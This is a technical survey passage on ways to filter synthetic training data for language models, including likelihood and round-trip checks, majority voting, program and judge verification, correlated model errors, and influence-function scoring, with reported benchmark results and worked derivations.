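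The choice of checker also matters. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends using a model other than the target model, preferably a stronger one. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) has GPT-4 answer its own questions again without seeing its first answers. This can expose ambiguous questions, but if GPT-4 has learned something false about the subject, it will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

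### Likelihood against the round trip

Filtering by the generator's own probabilities instead takes less compute. Shakeri and colleagues generated ten question-answer pairs per passage and kept the five whose answers had the highest likelihoods. They also applied a round-trip check to the same generator's output. They then trained a BERT question-answering model on the synthetic pairs alone. The table gives the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the reference.

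| Test set | No filter | Likelihood | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.12 | 52.64 | 53.11 |
| BioASQ (biomedical abstracts) | 46.88 | 46.74 | 45.01 |
| NewsQA (news reports) | – | 43.99 | 45.04 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | – | 29.91 | 29.47 |

On Natural Questions, both filters gained more than five points, and the round trip's extra half point required running a second model over nearly 900,000 pairs. On BioASQ, likelihood beat the round trip, but neither filter improved on the unfiltered set. (The BioASQ figure for likelihood comes from the paper's main results. Its ablation table prints 48.40 there, which is the score after adding human-written examples.)

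The benefit also depended on the generator. The generator used for the results above wrote the question first, then answered it in a second pass over the passage. With a generator that wrote the question and answer in one pass, filtering by likelihood lowered the score on Natural Questions from 50.67 to 49.81.

These comparisons mix the effect of selection with the effect of size, because the unfiltered set was almost twice as large. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, the researchers sampled only five pairs per passage and kept them all. The trained model scored 52.20 on Natural Questions, almost the same as the 52.64 from the best five of ten. With human-written examples added to the training, the scores were 49.68 without selection and 52.03 with it, so selection may have helped there. Oddly, ten unfiltered pairs per passage produced a worse model than five, and results from single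 runs may differ by several points.

Likelihood carries some of the same information as the round trip. Shakeri and colleagues sorted the pairs by likelihood, divided them into groups of 200, and measured how closely the checker's answers overlapped with the generated ones in each group. Likelihood and overlap were strongly correlated, but only a very strict likelihood cutoff would guarantee a match.

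Yue, Yao and Sun (2022), in *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering*, found that both filters could do harm. They assumed a developer has 1,000 human-written examples of the target task. They fine-tuned the generator on these examples and gave it the answers, so it only had to write the questions.

Their own method trains an estimator to predict how useful each synthetic example is. The estimator scores a batch of 80 examples and keeps each one with a probability equal to its score. A copy of the question-answering model trains on the kept examples, and the change in its accuracy on the 1,000 human-written examples is the reward. A reinforcement-learning update then makes selections that led to gains more likely. The copy is reset, and the cycle repeats 2,000 times. At the end, the estimator scores the whole set and the filter keeps the top 60 percent.

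| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 52.9 | 58.3 |
| Round trip | 58.6 | 53.9 | 58.7 |
| Likelihood | 60.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 |
| Estimator | 61.3 | 54.5 | 62.3 |

On Natural Questions, filtering by likelihood or by round trip gave worse results than no filtering, and the estimator gave the best results. The order was the same with a larger question-answering model or a larger generator. The two filters probably hurt because this generator made fewer mistakes than the one in the earlier study. It had been given examples of the task, and it did not choose the answer phrases, so it could not pick bad ones. With less noise to remove, discarding 40 percent of the examples did more harm than good.

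Three annotators labeled 200 synthetic questions for whether each fit its answer and whether it was simpler than the question a person had written for the same answer. Likelihood filtering kept 51.7 percent of the non-trivial questions, round-trip filtering kept 47.5 percent, and the estimator kept 59.3 percent.

The likelihood filter and the estimator each kept 60 percent of the full sets, so random removal at that rate would have kept about 60 percent of the non-trivial questions. The round trip kept fewer examples, and random removal at its rate would have kept about 53 percent. So the estimator only avoided a bias against harder questions, while the other two filters removed them more often than chance. The gaps amount to at most about two dozen questions, but they fit how the filters work, since a question that the checker can't answer fails the round trip even if it is good.

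### Several checkers, and new answers for rejected questions

Using several checkers makes the filter less dependent on one model's mistakes. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) trained six copies of a question-answering model from different random seeds and counted how many gave the intended answer to each question. They compared this with filters based on one model's confidence and with influence functions, which estimate each example's effect on validation loss.

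The aim was to train a model that handles hard questions well. The generator was trained partly on AdversarialQA, a set of questions people wrote to fool particular models. The table shows the percentage of exact matches after training RoBERTa-Large on each synthetic set. The last two columns cover questions that fooled the older model BiDAF and questions that fooled RoBERTa.

| Filter | Pairs kept | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled RoBERTa |
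|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 566,730 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 25.2 |
| Confidence in the chosen answer phrase | 362,281 | 68.4 | 42.9 | 28.0 |
| Generator's confidence in the question | 566,725 | 69.3 | 43.5 | 26.2 |
| Influence functions | 288,636 | 68.1 | 43.7 | 27.4 |
| All six models agree with the answer | 250,188 | 74.2 | 55.1 | 31.9 |
| Relabelling | 528,694 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 35.2 |
| Relabelling and phrase confidence | 380,785 | 75.1 | 56.5 | 36.0 |

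The row for the generator's confidence is closest to a perplexity filter. No cutoff tested did better than one that removed only five pairs. Removing so few pairs can hardly matter, so the gain of about one point on SQuAD shows how much results vary between training runs. The confidence filters and influence functions mostly stayed within a few points of no filtering. Filtering by agreement among six models raised scores by 6 to 12 points while discarding more than half the pairs.

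Relabelling keeps many of the questions that this agreement rule discards. If at least five of the six models give the intended answer, the example stays unchanged. Otherwise, if at least two models agree with each other, their answer replaces the original. If no two models agree, the filter discards the example. Relabelling kept 93 percent of the pairs, and the trained model scored 3.3 points higher on the questions that RoBERTa had answered incorrectly, but 1.2 points lower on the easier questions that BiDAF had answered incorrectly.

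This is a good reason to try relabelling examples before rejecting them when the questions are sound but the answers are unreliable. Relabelling also changes what the target model learns, since the new answers come from the checkers. If two checkers share a mistake, they can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The six models differed only in their random seeds, which makes shared mistakes more likely than with models from different sources.

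### Majority votes

A majority vote needs only one model. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the filter counts the final answers. Suppose 11 of 16 attempts at a maths problem end in 42, three end in 40 and two in 36. The filter takes 42 as the answer and discards the attempts that disagree, or discards the whole problem if the share of attempts ending in 42 is below a cutoff.

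Voting can catch a single wrong digit that hardly changes a long solution's perplexity, if the other attempts don't repeat it. But for 100,000 problems with 5,000-token solutions, a perplexity filter only has to read 500 million tokens, while voting with sixteen attempts at each problem requires generating 8 billion.

The size of the majority is a clue to whether its answer is correct. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), which trained a four-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the probability that the most common answer was correct fell almost linearly as its vote count fell. A cutoff on the vote share is therefore more useful than accepting whichever answer wins.

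*CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) combines a vote with a round trip. The generator writes a problem and a target answer, a model attempts the problem several times, and the filter keeps the problem only if the majority answer matches the target. This worked better than plain self-consistency, which checks only whether the attempts agree with each other. The target answer adds another check because the generator produced it while writing the problem.

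Open-ended prompts have no single answer to count votes for, so *CoT-Self-Instruct* scores each prompt by the lowest rating among its responses. The researchers found that using one cutoff for the whole set shifted the mix of topics, because score ranges differed between categories. Ranking within each category avoids this, as it does for perplexity cutoffs.

Filtering by a vote can beat filtering by the known answer, partly because it keeps more data. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a model answered each question about an image 16 times. The researchers paired the majority answer with a different one and trained a judge model to pick the better of the two. On two benchmarks, this judge did 8.6 and 9.5 percent better than one trained on pairs selected using the correct answers. When the researchers cut the majority-vote set to the size of the correct-answer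 set, the judge trained on it did worse than the one trained on the full set.

### Programs, tests and judges

A program can check a result without relying on another model. It can run generated code against tests, compare a final number with a reference, or verify a formal proof. Running the check is usually quick, but building the test takes more work, especially for agents, which are models that carry out a task through many commands. The record of an agent's messages, commands and results is called a trajectory.

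*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this work. A model writes each task's tests inside the software environment that the agent will use, and the pipeline keeps only trajectories that pass every test. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on this data raised its score by 11.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and by 13.8 points on a benchmark with several rounds of requests. These gains combine the effects of the new tasks, a stronger model's solutions and the tests, so they do not measure the effect of the tests alone.

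When a correct answer can take many forms, a model can judge whether two answers match. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether GPT-4o's answer means the same as the known answer. People who checked its decisions found that it wrongly rejected more solutions than it wrongly accepted. Such caution helps keep bad examples out but discards more good ones.

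Checking answers does not always produce a better model. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test in *OpenThoughts* on reasoning data, which consists of long worked solutions written by a stronger model. They generated 63,200 solutions with DeepSeek-R1, applied each filter, and drew 31,600 solutions from what remained. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and averaged each resulting model's scores on eight benchmarks in maths, code and science. The table covers filters for the maths data.

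| Filter | Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 |
| Random removal | 31,600 | 41.6 |
| Shortest solutions kept | 31,600 | 41.1 |
| Non-English solutions removed | 31,600 | 41.1 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 |
| Solutions with long paragraphs removed | 31,600 | 38.0 |

The standard errors are about half a point, so verification did slightly worse than random removal. Majority voting did not beat the unfiltered set either. For code and science, some filters did better than random removal, but training on the unfiltered data gave similar results. The researchers dropped the filtering step from their pipeline.

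One likely reason is that DeepSeek-R1 fails most often on hard problems, so removing its wrong solutions leaves an easier set. Filtering may also discard many correct steps from long solutions that end wrongly. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) supports the first explanation. In that study, the model that wrote the training solutions could solve only 768 of the problems unaided. It solved others with hints, and adding those solutions raised the trained model's average proof score by 0.17. After faulty and over-hinted solutions were filtered out, the trained model's accuracy on the AIME maths competition was more than four points higher than with the 768 correct solutions alone.

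A check on the final result also misses bad methods that happen to succeed. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that look for the cause of a fault in a data system. In 27 to 33 percent of the trajectories that ended with the right cause, the agent had not gathered the evidence to support it. These lucky or shortcut solutions made up a larger share of all attempts by stronger models (5.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 16.7 percent for GPT-5-mini and 26.7 percent for GPT-5), because those models reach the right answer more often.

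Several recent pipelines therefore examine the steps as well as the result. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a model reads each full trajectory and decides whether to keep it, with instructions not to base the decision solely on final success or failure.

*ClawTrack* (2026) tested this approach by training models on 5,000 of about 20,000 trajectories, chosen either for the best step scores or at random from those that had reached the right result. The trajectories chosen by step score gave better results at all three model sizes. On Pass@3, which counts tasks the model solves at least once in three tries, the gains were 10, 16 and 19 for models with 14, 30 and 80 billion parameters. Scoring added about 21 percent to the input tokens the agents had already used.

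The choice between judging steps and checking results can be less clear. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trains agents to fine-tune other models. Filtering its trajectories by behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, against 26.13 for filtering by outcome. But outcome filtering improved results in 8 of 12 settings and behaviour filtering in 7. The main difference was reliability, since agents trained on the outcome-filtered set completed no successful training runs in two settings.

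An October 2026 experiment suggests that program checks and language-model grading work best together. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, a pipeline that sets office-style tasks such as preparing a report from a folder of files. A program checks exact values and the state of the files, and a language model grades the content against written criteria. The researchers built three training sets of 1,000 trajectories each. Trajectories had to score at least 0.7 out of 1 on the program's checks for the first set, on the model's grades for the second, and on the average of the two for the third. The researchers then fine-tuned the same 35-billion-parameter model on each set and tested each version on two agent benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam and APEX.

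| Selection | Agents' Last Exam, score | Agents' Last Exam, tasks passed | APEX, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-judged | 15.62 | 4.8% | 11.18 |
| Program-checked | 14.89 | 4.8% | 10.92 |
| Average of both | 22.11 | 11.4% | 15.39 |

Model-judged and program-checked selection performed almost equally well, and averaging the two scores raised the result by about 6.5 points on the first benchmark and 4 on the second. This is probably because each check catches problems the other misses, such as an unreadable layout in a spreadsheet with the right totals, or a wrong total in a well-written report.

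The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The pass rates are consistent with 5 and 12 tasks out of 105, and there was no random selection for comparison. In a separate experiment on the amount of data, a model trained on 1,000 WorkForge trajectories scored about 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam, the same as with model-judged selection, so either check alone may have added little. Both checks also cover only the finished work, and few experts have reviewed their decisions.

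### When models agree on the same wrong answer

The main weakness of agreement filters is that models can make the same mistake. In the invented example below, the generator and the checker are each right 80 percent of the time, but in the last column their errors tend to coincide.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checker also wrong when the generator is wrong | 20% | 60% |
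| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 25% | 87% |
| Correct examples kept, as a share of all examples | 64% | 72% |
| Wrong examples kept, as a share of all examples | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Noise in the kept set | 1.5% | 12.7% |

With unrelated errors, the check lowers the noise from 20 percent to 1.5 percent. With shared errors, it removes only about half of the wrong examples, and the noise stays at 12.7 percent. The share of examples that pass is 65 percent with unrelated errors and 82 percent with shared errors. A developer who saw only that share could not tell which case applied, because a high pass rate can come from a good generator or from a checker that repeats the generator's mistakes.

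Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 60 percent on the other, about twice the expected rates or more. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a stronger checker is not necessarily more independent than a weaker one.

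The 87 percent in the table comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). It is how often models that missed a question picked the same wrong option. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

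Agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence of correctness than one might hope. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered 46 difficult science questions, and all four missed the same six. When models from the two companies shared a wrong answer, each model also gave it consistently over repeated attempts, so a vote among one model's answers would have passed it too. The sample is small, and some of the questions may be faulty.

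Training on a model's own majority answers can reinforce its errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong much more often on harder problems. When it is wrong, each round of training makes that answer more likely, which gives it a larger majority in the next round. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own majority answers to questions about charts. Accuracy fell on chart types left out of training, and where the original majority was wrong, the wrong answer became more entrenched. An earlier study using a similar method had reported gains on nine benchmarks, so the result depends on how often the majority is right before training.

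Several methods try to make majority votes more reliable. For example, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the next one. With 16 attempts, a 13 to 2 result might pass, but 7 to 6 would not. This removes answers with weak support, but it doesn't remove wrong answers that a large majority of attempts agree on.

*Dual Consensus* (2026) addresses confident mistakes by holding a second vote with a copy of the model that has been through training to suppress the dominant answer. If p₀ and p₁ are an answer's shares in the first and second votes, its score is

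score = 2 × p₀ × p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose a wrong answer falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, while the right one rises from 30 percent to 35 percent. Their scores are 0.17 and 0.32, so the right answer wins. The method relies on suppression hurting the wrong answer more than the right one. If the model has never learned the right answer, neither vote can produce it.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead gives more weight to solutions that pass a check with an external tool. This does more to solve the problem because the evidence no longer comes only from the model's own answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same distinction, concluding that refinements to voting reduce the problem but leave the labels dependent on what the model already tends to answer.

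Another reply is that many wrong labels do little harm. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer. The model learns from a batch of problems at once, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to that problem. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly if their effects add up across problems. When they randomly flipped up to 30 percent of the correct rewards, the direction of the update stayed the same, but flipping the same fraction by a rule that applied to every problem destroyed that direction.

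Their formula shows why. In a large batch, if wrong and right labels have effects of similar size, the misdirection of the update relative to its correct part approaches

misdirection = error rate × √( ρ(errors) / ρ(correct) )

where ρ measures how far the effects of different problems point in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, ρ(errors) is 0 and so is the misdirection, whatever the error rate. With 30 percent errors, ρ(errors) of 0.045 and ρ(correct) of 0.02, which are close to values measured in two of the models, the misdirection is 0.45. The wrong part of the update is then nearly half as large as the right part.

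This result comes from reinforcement learning on fresh attempts, so it does not transfer directly to a fixed set of synthetic examples that a model may see many times. Even there, training with correct rewards ended with better results. But the result helps separate which wrong answers pass the filter from how much harm they do. A wrong answer passes when two models agree on it, while the harm depends on whether the wrong answers to different questions have something in common.

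A checker can miss errors that it shares with the generator. A generator that names a country's largest city when asked for its capital will answer Sydney for Australia and Koror for Palau. A checker that makes the same mistake will accept both answers, and the resulting examples will teach the target model that a country's largest city is its capital. For facts like these, the checker should look up the answer in a reference source instead of relying on what it learned in training.

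The pass rate doesn't measure how often the models agree on a wrong answer, so someone has to look up the answers for a sample of the examples they agreed on. A sample of 100 is enough to detect a serious problem. If none of the 100 answers is wrong, the error rate among all the agreed examples is probably below 3 percent.

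## Filtering by influence on the trained model

Agreement filters test whether an answer is right, but the target model may learn nothing from a right answer and may still benefit from a flawed one. Filtering by influence instead estimates how much adding an example would change the trained model's loss on a validation set, a trusted set of questions and answers held out of training. Measuring this directly would mean training the model with and without each example, which would take 100,000 extra training runs for 100,000 examples. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, replace those runs with a formula. Bartolo and colleagues tried them as a filter with little success, and Yue and colleagues used trial and error to train their estimator to make a similar judgement.

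### Deriving the score

When a model has finished training on N examples, its parameters are at a minimum of the training loss. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so it is zero at the minimum.

1. Add a new example to the training loss with a small weight ε. If the gradient of the example's own loss is g, the total gradient at the old parameters is now ε × g instead of zero.

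2. Further training moves the parameters until the total gradient is zero again. The distance depends on how sharply the training loss curves, which the Hessian, H, records. This matrix gives the change in each entry of the gradient as each parameter moves, so a small move d changes the gradient by H × d. Solving H × d + ε × g = 0 gives d = −ε × H⁻¹ × g, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.

3. Let v be the gradient of the validation loss. The move d changes that loss by v · d, the sum of the products of matching entries. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

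influence = −v · (H⁻¹ × g)

4. Each ordinary example has a weight of 1/N, so adding one changes the validation loss by about influence / N.

A positive score marks a harmful example, since adding it raises the validation loss. A negative score marks a helpful one.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the validation gradient is (1, −2), and the Hessian is the identity matrix, which leaves g unchanged. Decreasing the first parameter or increasing the second then lowers the validation loss.

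| Example gradient | v · g | Influence | Change in validation loss if N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | −2.5 | −0.0025 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 − 2 = −3 | +3 | +0.003 |

Training moves parameters against the gradient. The example in the top row lowers the first parameter and raises the second, and both changes help. The other example moves both parameters the wrong way.

The Hessian can change whether an example counts as helpful or harmful. An example with gradient (−3, −2) has an influence of −1 when the Hessian is the identity, so it looks helpful. If the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the second parameter, that parameter moves only a tenth as far. The influence becomes −(−3 + 0.4) = +2.6, so the example is harmful.

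Perplexity depends only on the size of an example's loss, while influence depends on the direction of its gradient, so two examples can have equal perplexity and opposite influence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.05 to each of 20 towns as the capital of Palau. A synthetic example with the right town and one with a wrong town both have an answer perplexity of 20. If the validation set contains the same question, their influence on validation loss, calculated with respect to the model's raw scores for the towns and with an identity Hessian, is −0.95 for the right answer and +0.05 for the wrong one.

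### Cost and the validation set

Zhang and Gross compare the computation that each score needs per example. Perplexity takes one forward pass, while influence also takes a backward pass to get the gradient and a product with the inverse Hessian. A backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so influence takes about three times as much computation as perplexity before counting the inverse-Hessian product.

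Nobody computes the full Hessian of a language model, because a model with a billion parameters would have a Hessian with 10^18 entries. Instead, iterative methods approximate its product with a single vector. Because the Hessian is symmetric, that vector can be the validation gradient, which is the same for every example:

influence = −(H⁻¹ × v) · g

The product in brackets then needs computing only once, and each example requires one gradient and one dot product. But a gradient has one entry per model parameter, so with a billion parameters at four bytes each, each example's gradient takes up 4 gigabytes. Practical methods therefore compress the gradients, use only some layers, or never write out the full gradient.

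Building the validation set takes more care than computing influence. As with the clean data for reducible loss, people should write or check the validation answers, or examples that repeat the generator's mistakes will look helpful. The set should also cover every skill the model needs, because the score doesn't reflect improvements in skills the set doesn't test.

### Dropping examples with positive influence

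*Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning* (Yang, Malaviya and colleagues, 2020) applies the formula to synthetic examples. Its method, G-DAUG, fine-tunes copies of GPT-2 to write multiple-choice questions, right answers and wrong answers, then drops every example with a positive estimated influence. The target model, RoBERTa, trains first on the remaining synthetic examples and then on the human-written ones, so that the later training can correct mistakes learned from the synthetic data.

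The researchers compared influence with random selection and with a rule that picks examples to maximise the number of distinct words in the set. All the synthetic sets were the same size. The table shows test accuracy in percent, except for WinoGrande, where the score summarises performance over several sizes of human-written training set.

| Synthetic examples added | CommonsenseQA | WinoGrande | CODAH | HellaSwag | Average |
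|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| Random | 71.8 | 70.9 | 83.6 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Influence filter | 72.1 | 70.9 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Distinct words | 72.3 | 71.2 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| Influence filter, then distinct words | 72.6 | 71.4 | 84.0 | 76.8 | 76.2 |

Most of the gain came from simply adding synthetic data. The influence filter beat random selection by 0.2 points on average, no more than a filter based on counting words did. Using both filters gave 0.6 points, which suggests they correct different faults.

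The influence filter did better in a separate test on one size of WinoGrande. Training with 127,478 synthetic examples gave 74.4 percent accuracy when the filter selected them and 71.7 percent when they were selected at random, while using the whole pool of 380,700 gave 73.1 percent. If the researchers measured accuracy on the validation set that also guided the filter, the 74.4 percent overstates how well the filter works.

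On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the filter scored 48.5 percent and random selection 48.1, although many of the generated examples were noisy and one would expect filtering to help most in that case. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the filter did slightly worse than random selection (88.7 against 89.0 percent). Yang and colleagues suspect that it skewed the balance of labels. An influence filter can therefore reduce coverage just as a perplexity cutoff can, and its rejections need the same audit by label and topic.

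Correct labels mattered. When the researchers assigned labels at random to the synthetic WinoGrande questions, validation accuracy fell to 66.8 percent, nine points below the accuracy without synthetic data. They also asked people to answer 1,027 of the generated CommonsenseQA questions and to edit the answer choices where none was clearly right. Adding these questions gave about the same accuracy as G-DAUG with about 50 times as many. For a small task, paying people to check a thousand examples may be a better use of effort than computing influence scores for a hundred thousand.

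### When the validation set is noisy

A project with no human-labeled data has no trusted validation set. *ProGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the influence score to this case. GPT-2 XL writes reviews with a requested sentiment, and a small classifier trains on them using that sentiment as the label. GPT-2 XL also writes the validation set, so some of the validation labels are wrong.

ProGen changes the validation loss to reduce the effect of wrong validation labels. The ordinary loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the validation label. ProGen instead uses reverse cross-entropy, which is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the classifier gives one validation label a probability of 0.05, perhaps because the label is wrong, and another a probability of 0.5. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient on the label's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, so it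 is 1.9 times as large for the first label as for the second. Under reverse cross-entropy, the gradient is proportional to p × (1 − p), so it is only 0.19 times as large. The drawback is that a correct validation label also has little effect if the classifier is confidently wrong about it.

Instead of filtering, ProGen puts some of the 50 most helpful reviews into the prompt as examples for generating new ones. The table shows the accuracy of the trained classifier on reviews of films (SST-2), electronics (Elec) and restaurants (Yelp).

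| Reviews in the prompt | SST-2 | Elec | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.77 | 85.35 | 87.84 |
| Random synthetic | 86.81 | 87.94 | 87.96 |
| Most helpful, ordinary loss | 86.77 | 87.74 | 89.12 |
| Most helpful, reverse cross-entropy | 87.20 | 89.00 | 89.39 |
| Human-written, from the test set | 90.20 | 91.02 | 91.43 |

With the ordinary loss, the influence score did no better than random choice on two of the three sets. With reverse cross-entropy it beat random choice on all three, by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

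A removal test supports the adapted score. Ye and colleagues took a fixed synthetic set, removed the examples that each version of the score rated most helpful, and retrained the classifier. Test loss rose more when the score used reverse cross-entropy. Removing random examples hardly hurt accuracy, even when only 10 percent of the set remained. With a clean validation set, the two losses performed similarly, so the change is worth making only when the validation labels are doubtful.

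Because the classifier was small, scoring 10,000 reviews against the whole validation set took only about seven minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers still scored only a sample of the reviews in each round. They used the feedback for only half of the generation because using it throughout made the reviews less varied.

### Whether influence predicts accuracy

Newer methods usually leave out the Hessian and estimate the effect of one training step, rather than the effect of training to a new minimum. A step of size η moves the parameters by −η × g, so the validation loss falls by about η × (v · g). Leaving out the Hessian makes the score practical for large models, but the score can have the wrong sign when curvature matters, as in the example with gradient (−3, −2). These methods also usually reverse the sign convention, so a positive score marks a helpful example in the work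 described below.

In *OptimSyn*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score predicts the result of fine-tuning. Their version compares the direction of the validation gradient with the update an example would cause under Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, and sums the agreement over several saved copies of the model. They drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic question-answer pairs, averaged the scores in each subset, fine-tuned a model on it, and measured the model's accuracy.

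Subsets with higher average influence gave higher accuracy. A curve fitted to the results explained 57 percent of the variation in accuracy among the subsets of 2,000 and 54 percent among the subsets of 4,000. At the high end, further increases in influence brought smaller gains in accuracy.

This is good evidence that influence scores can compare whole sets of synthetic data. It is weaker evidence for using them to reject single examples, because averaging over 2,000 scores cancels much of the error in each. A team can repeat the test on its own data with about ten small fine-tuning runs before relying on the score.

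Fan and colleagues use the score as a reward. For each source document, one model writes a rubric, a list of requirements for a good question and answer, and a generator follows it. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics whose output has high influence. Trained on this data, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 57.0 percent on history questions, against 52.8 percent with the best of eight existing datasets. On health questions it scored 57.0 percent, below the 60.5 percent from the best existing dataset. The medical validation set was the test split of MedQA, which the paper also uses as a benchmark, so the reported MedQA score may be too high.

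### Filtering during training

An influence score goes out of date as the model learns. *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) describes FROST, which recomputes the score at every step. FROST needs no held-out set because it uses the gradient of the real training data in place of the validation gradient.

1. For about the first 5 percent of training, update the model on real examples only, and keep a running average of their gradients.

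2. After that, draw a batch of synthetic examples at each step alongside a batch of real ones. Score each synthetic example by the product of its gradient with the running average.

3. Compare the batch's average score with those of recent batches. If it is no more than 0.025 standard deviations below their mean and no more than one above, keep the whole batch.

4. Otherwise, reject the examples that score in the lowest quarter of the batch, along with any extremely high scores.

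The upper limits exist because the highest-scoring examples were not the best training data. In an image classification experiment, the researchers continued training the same partly trained model on batches with low, medium or high scores. The high-scoring batches raised accuracy faster at first, but after 30 steps accuracy was 57.2 percent with those batches and 59.9 percent with the medium-scoring ones. An example with a large gradient gets a high score but also causes a large training step, and the estimate is accurate only for small steps.

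FROST's main language test used 8,659 human-written pairs of a question and a database query, and 34,636 synthetic pairs. The researchers fine-tuned a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct, and counted the generated queries that returned the right result. Each selection method rejected 20.4 percent of the synthetic pairs.

| Training data | Correct results (%) |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 57.1 |
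| Real and all synthetic pairs | 64.8 |
| Random rejection | 64.1 |
| Largest gradients kept | 64.2 |
| GREATS, an earlier gradient-matching method | 65.3 |
| FROST | 65.7 |

FROST beat random rejection by 1.6 points and the full set by 0.9, or about nine of the roughly 1,000 test questions. It beat GREATS by about four questions, so the experiment supports filtering by gradient more than it supports FROST's particular rules. Compared with the full set, FROST raised accuracy from 39.2 to 42.8 percent on the hardest questions but lowered it from 56.9 to 54.6 percent on the next hardest.

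FROST gave a clearer result on a noisier dataset. Meta's researchers trained a model to predict whether people will buy something after seeing an advertisement, using synthetic examples in which the advertisement credited with a purchase was a guess. Adding all of these examples to the real data increased the model's error by 0.211 percent. Randomly rejecting 70 percent of them still left the error 0.023 percent higher than with real data alone, while FROST rejected only 36 percent and reduced the error by 0.096 percent. Earlier advertising studies treated a change of 0.02 percent as significant. The filter therefore seems most useful when the unfiltered data makes the model worse.

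To save computation, FROST uses only the gradient of one layer near the model's output. It reduced training throughput by 6.8 percent on images and 5.7 percent on advertisements. The method still needs enough real data to define the goal. It probably undervalues synthetic examples that teach skills missing from the real data, because their gradients may not point in the same direction as those of the real examples.

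### Influence and perplexity on the same data

Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, computed both scores for the same examples. They trained a model with about one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code from GitHub. Then, for each of 20,000 unseen files in ten languages, they trained the model for one step on that file alone and measured how much the loss fell on a set of programming problems. This measures the effect of a single step directly, so it needs neither gradient products nor a Hessian.

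The researchers continued training on either the 10,000 files with the highest influence scores or the 10,000 with the lowest, and the high-scoring half gave better results on most of seven tasks. They did not test a random half, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the high-scoring half is than random selection. The validation problems also came from the benchmarks they used for testing.

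They then grouped the files by perplexity and averaged the influence in each group. For most tasks, average influence was highest at low and high perplexity and lowest in between, a pattern that was clearest for Java problems. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, average influence rose with perplexity and then fell, and on MBPP's short Python programs it rose steadily.

When the curve is U-shaped, rejecting both tails, as Yu and colleagues did with their code data, would remove the files with the highest average influence and keep those in the middle, which have the lowest. The same cut would be right for DS-1000, so the best place to cut depends on the task as well as on the scores.

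Small gradients may explain the left side of the U. Most of the group averages were slightly below zero, so a training step on a typical file made the model slightly worse at the test problems. A very predictable file hardly changes the model, so its influence stays close to zero, which is above average. Such files may be harmless but not useful. The rise on the right could mean that the model learns more from unfamiliar code, but most files had a perplexity below 4, so those averages are based on fewer files.

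The curves were also nearly flat. Most group averages lay between −0.0004 and 0, while the scores of individual files in a single language typically had a standard deviation of 0.0004 to 0.002. Scores therefore varied more among files with the same perplexity than between groups, and Xing and colleagues conclude that perplexity can't identify the most useful files. GPT-4o's ratings of each file's educational value were no better at identifying them.

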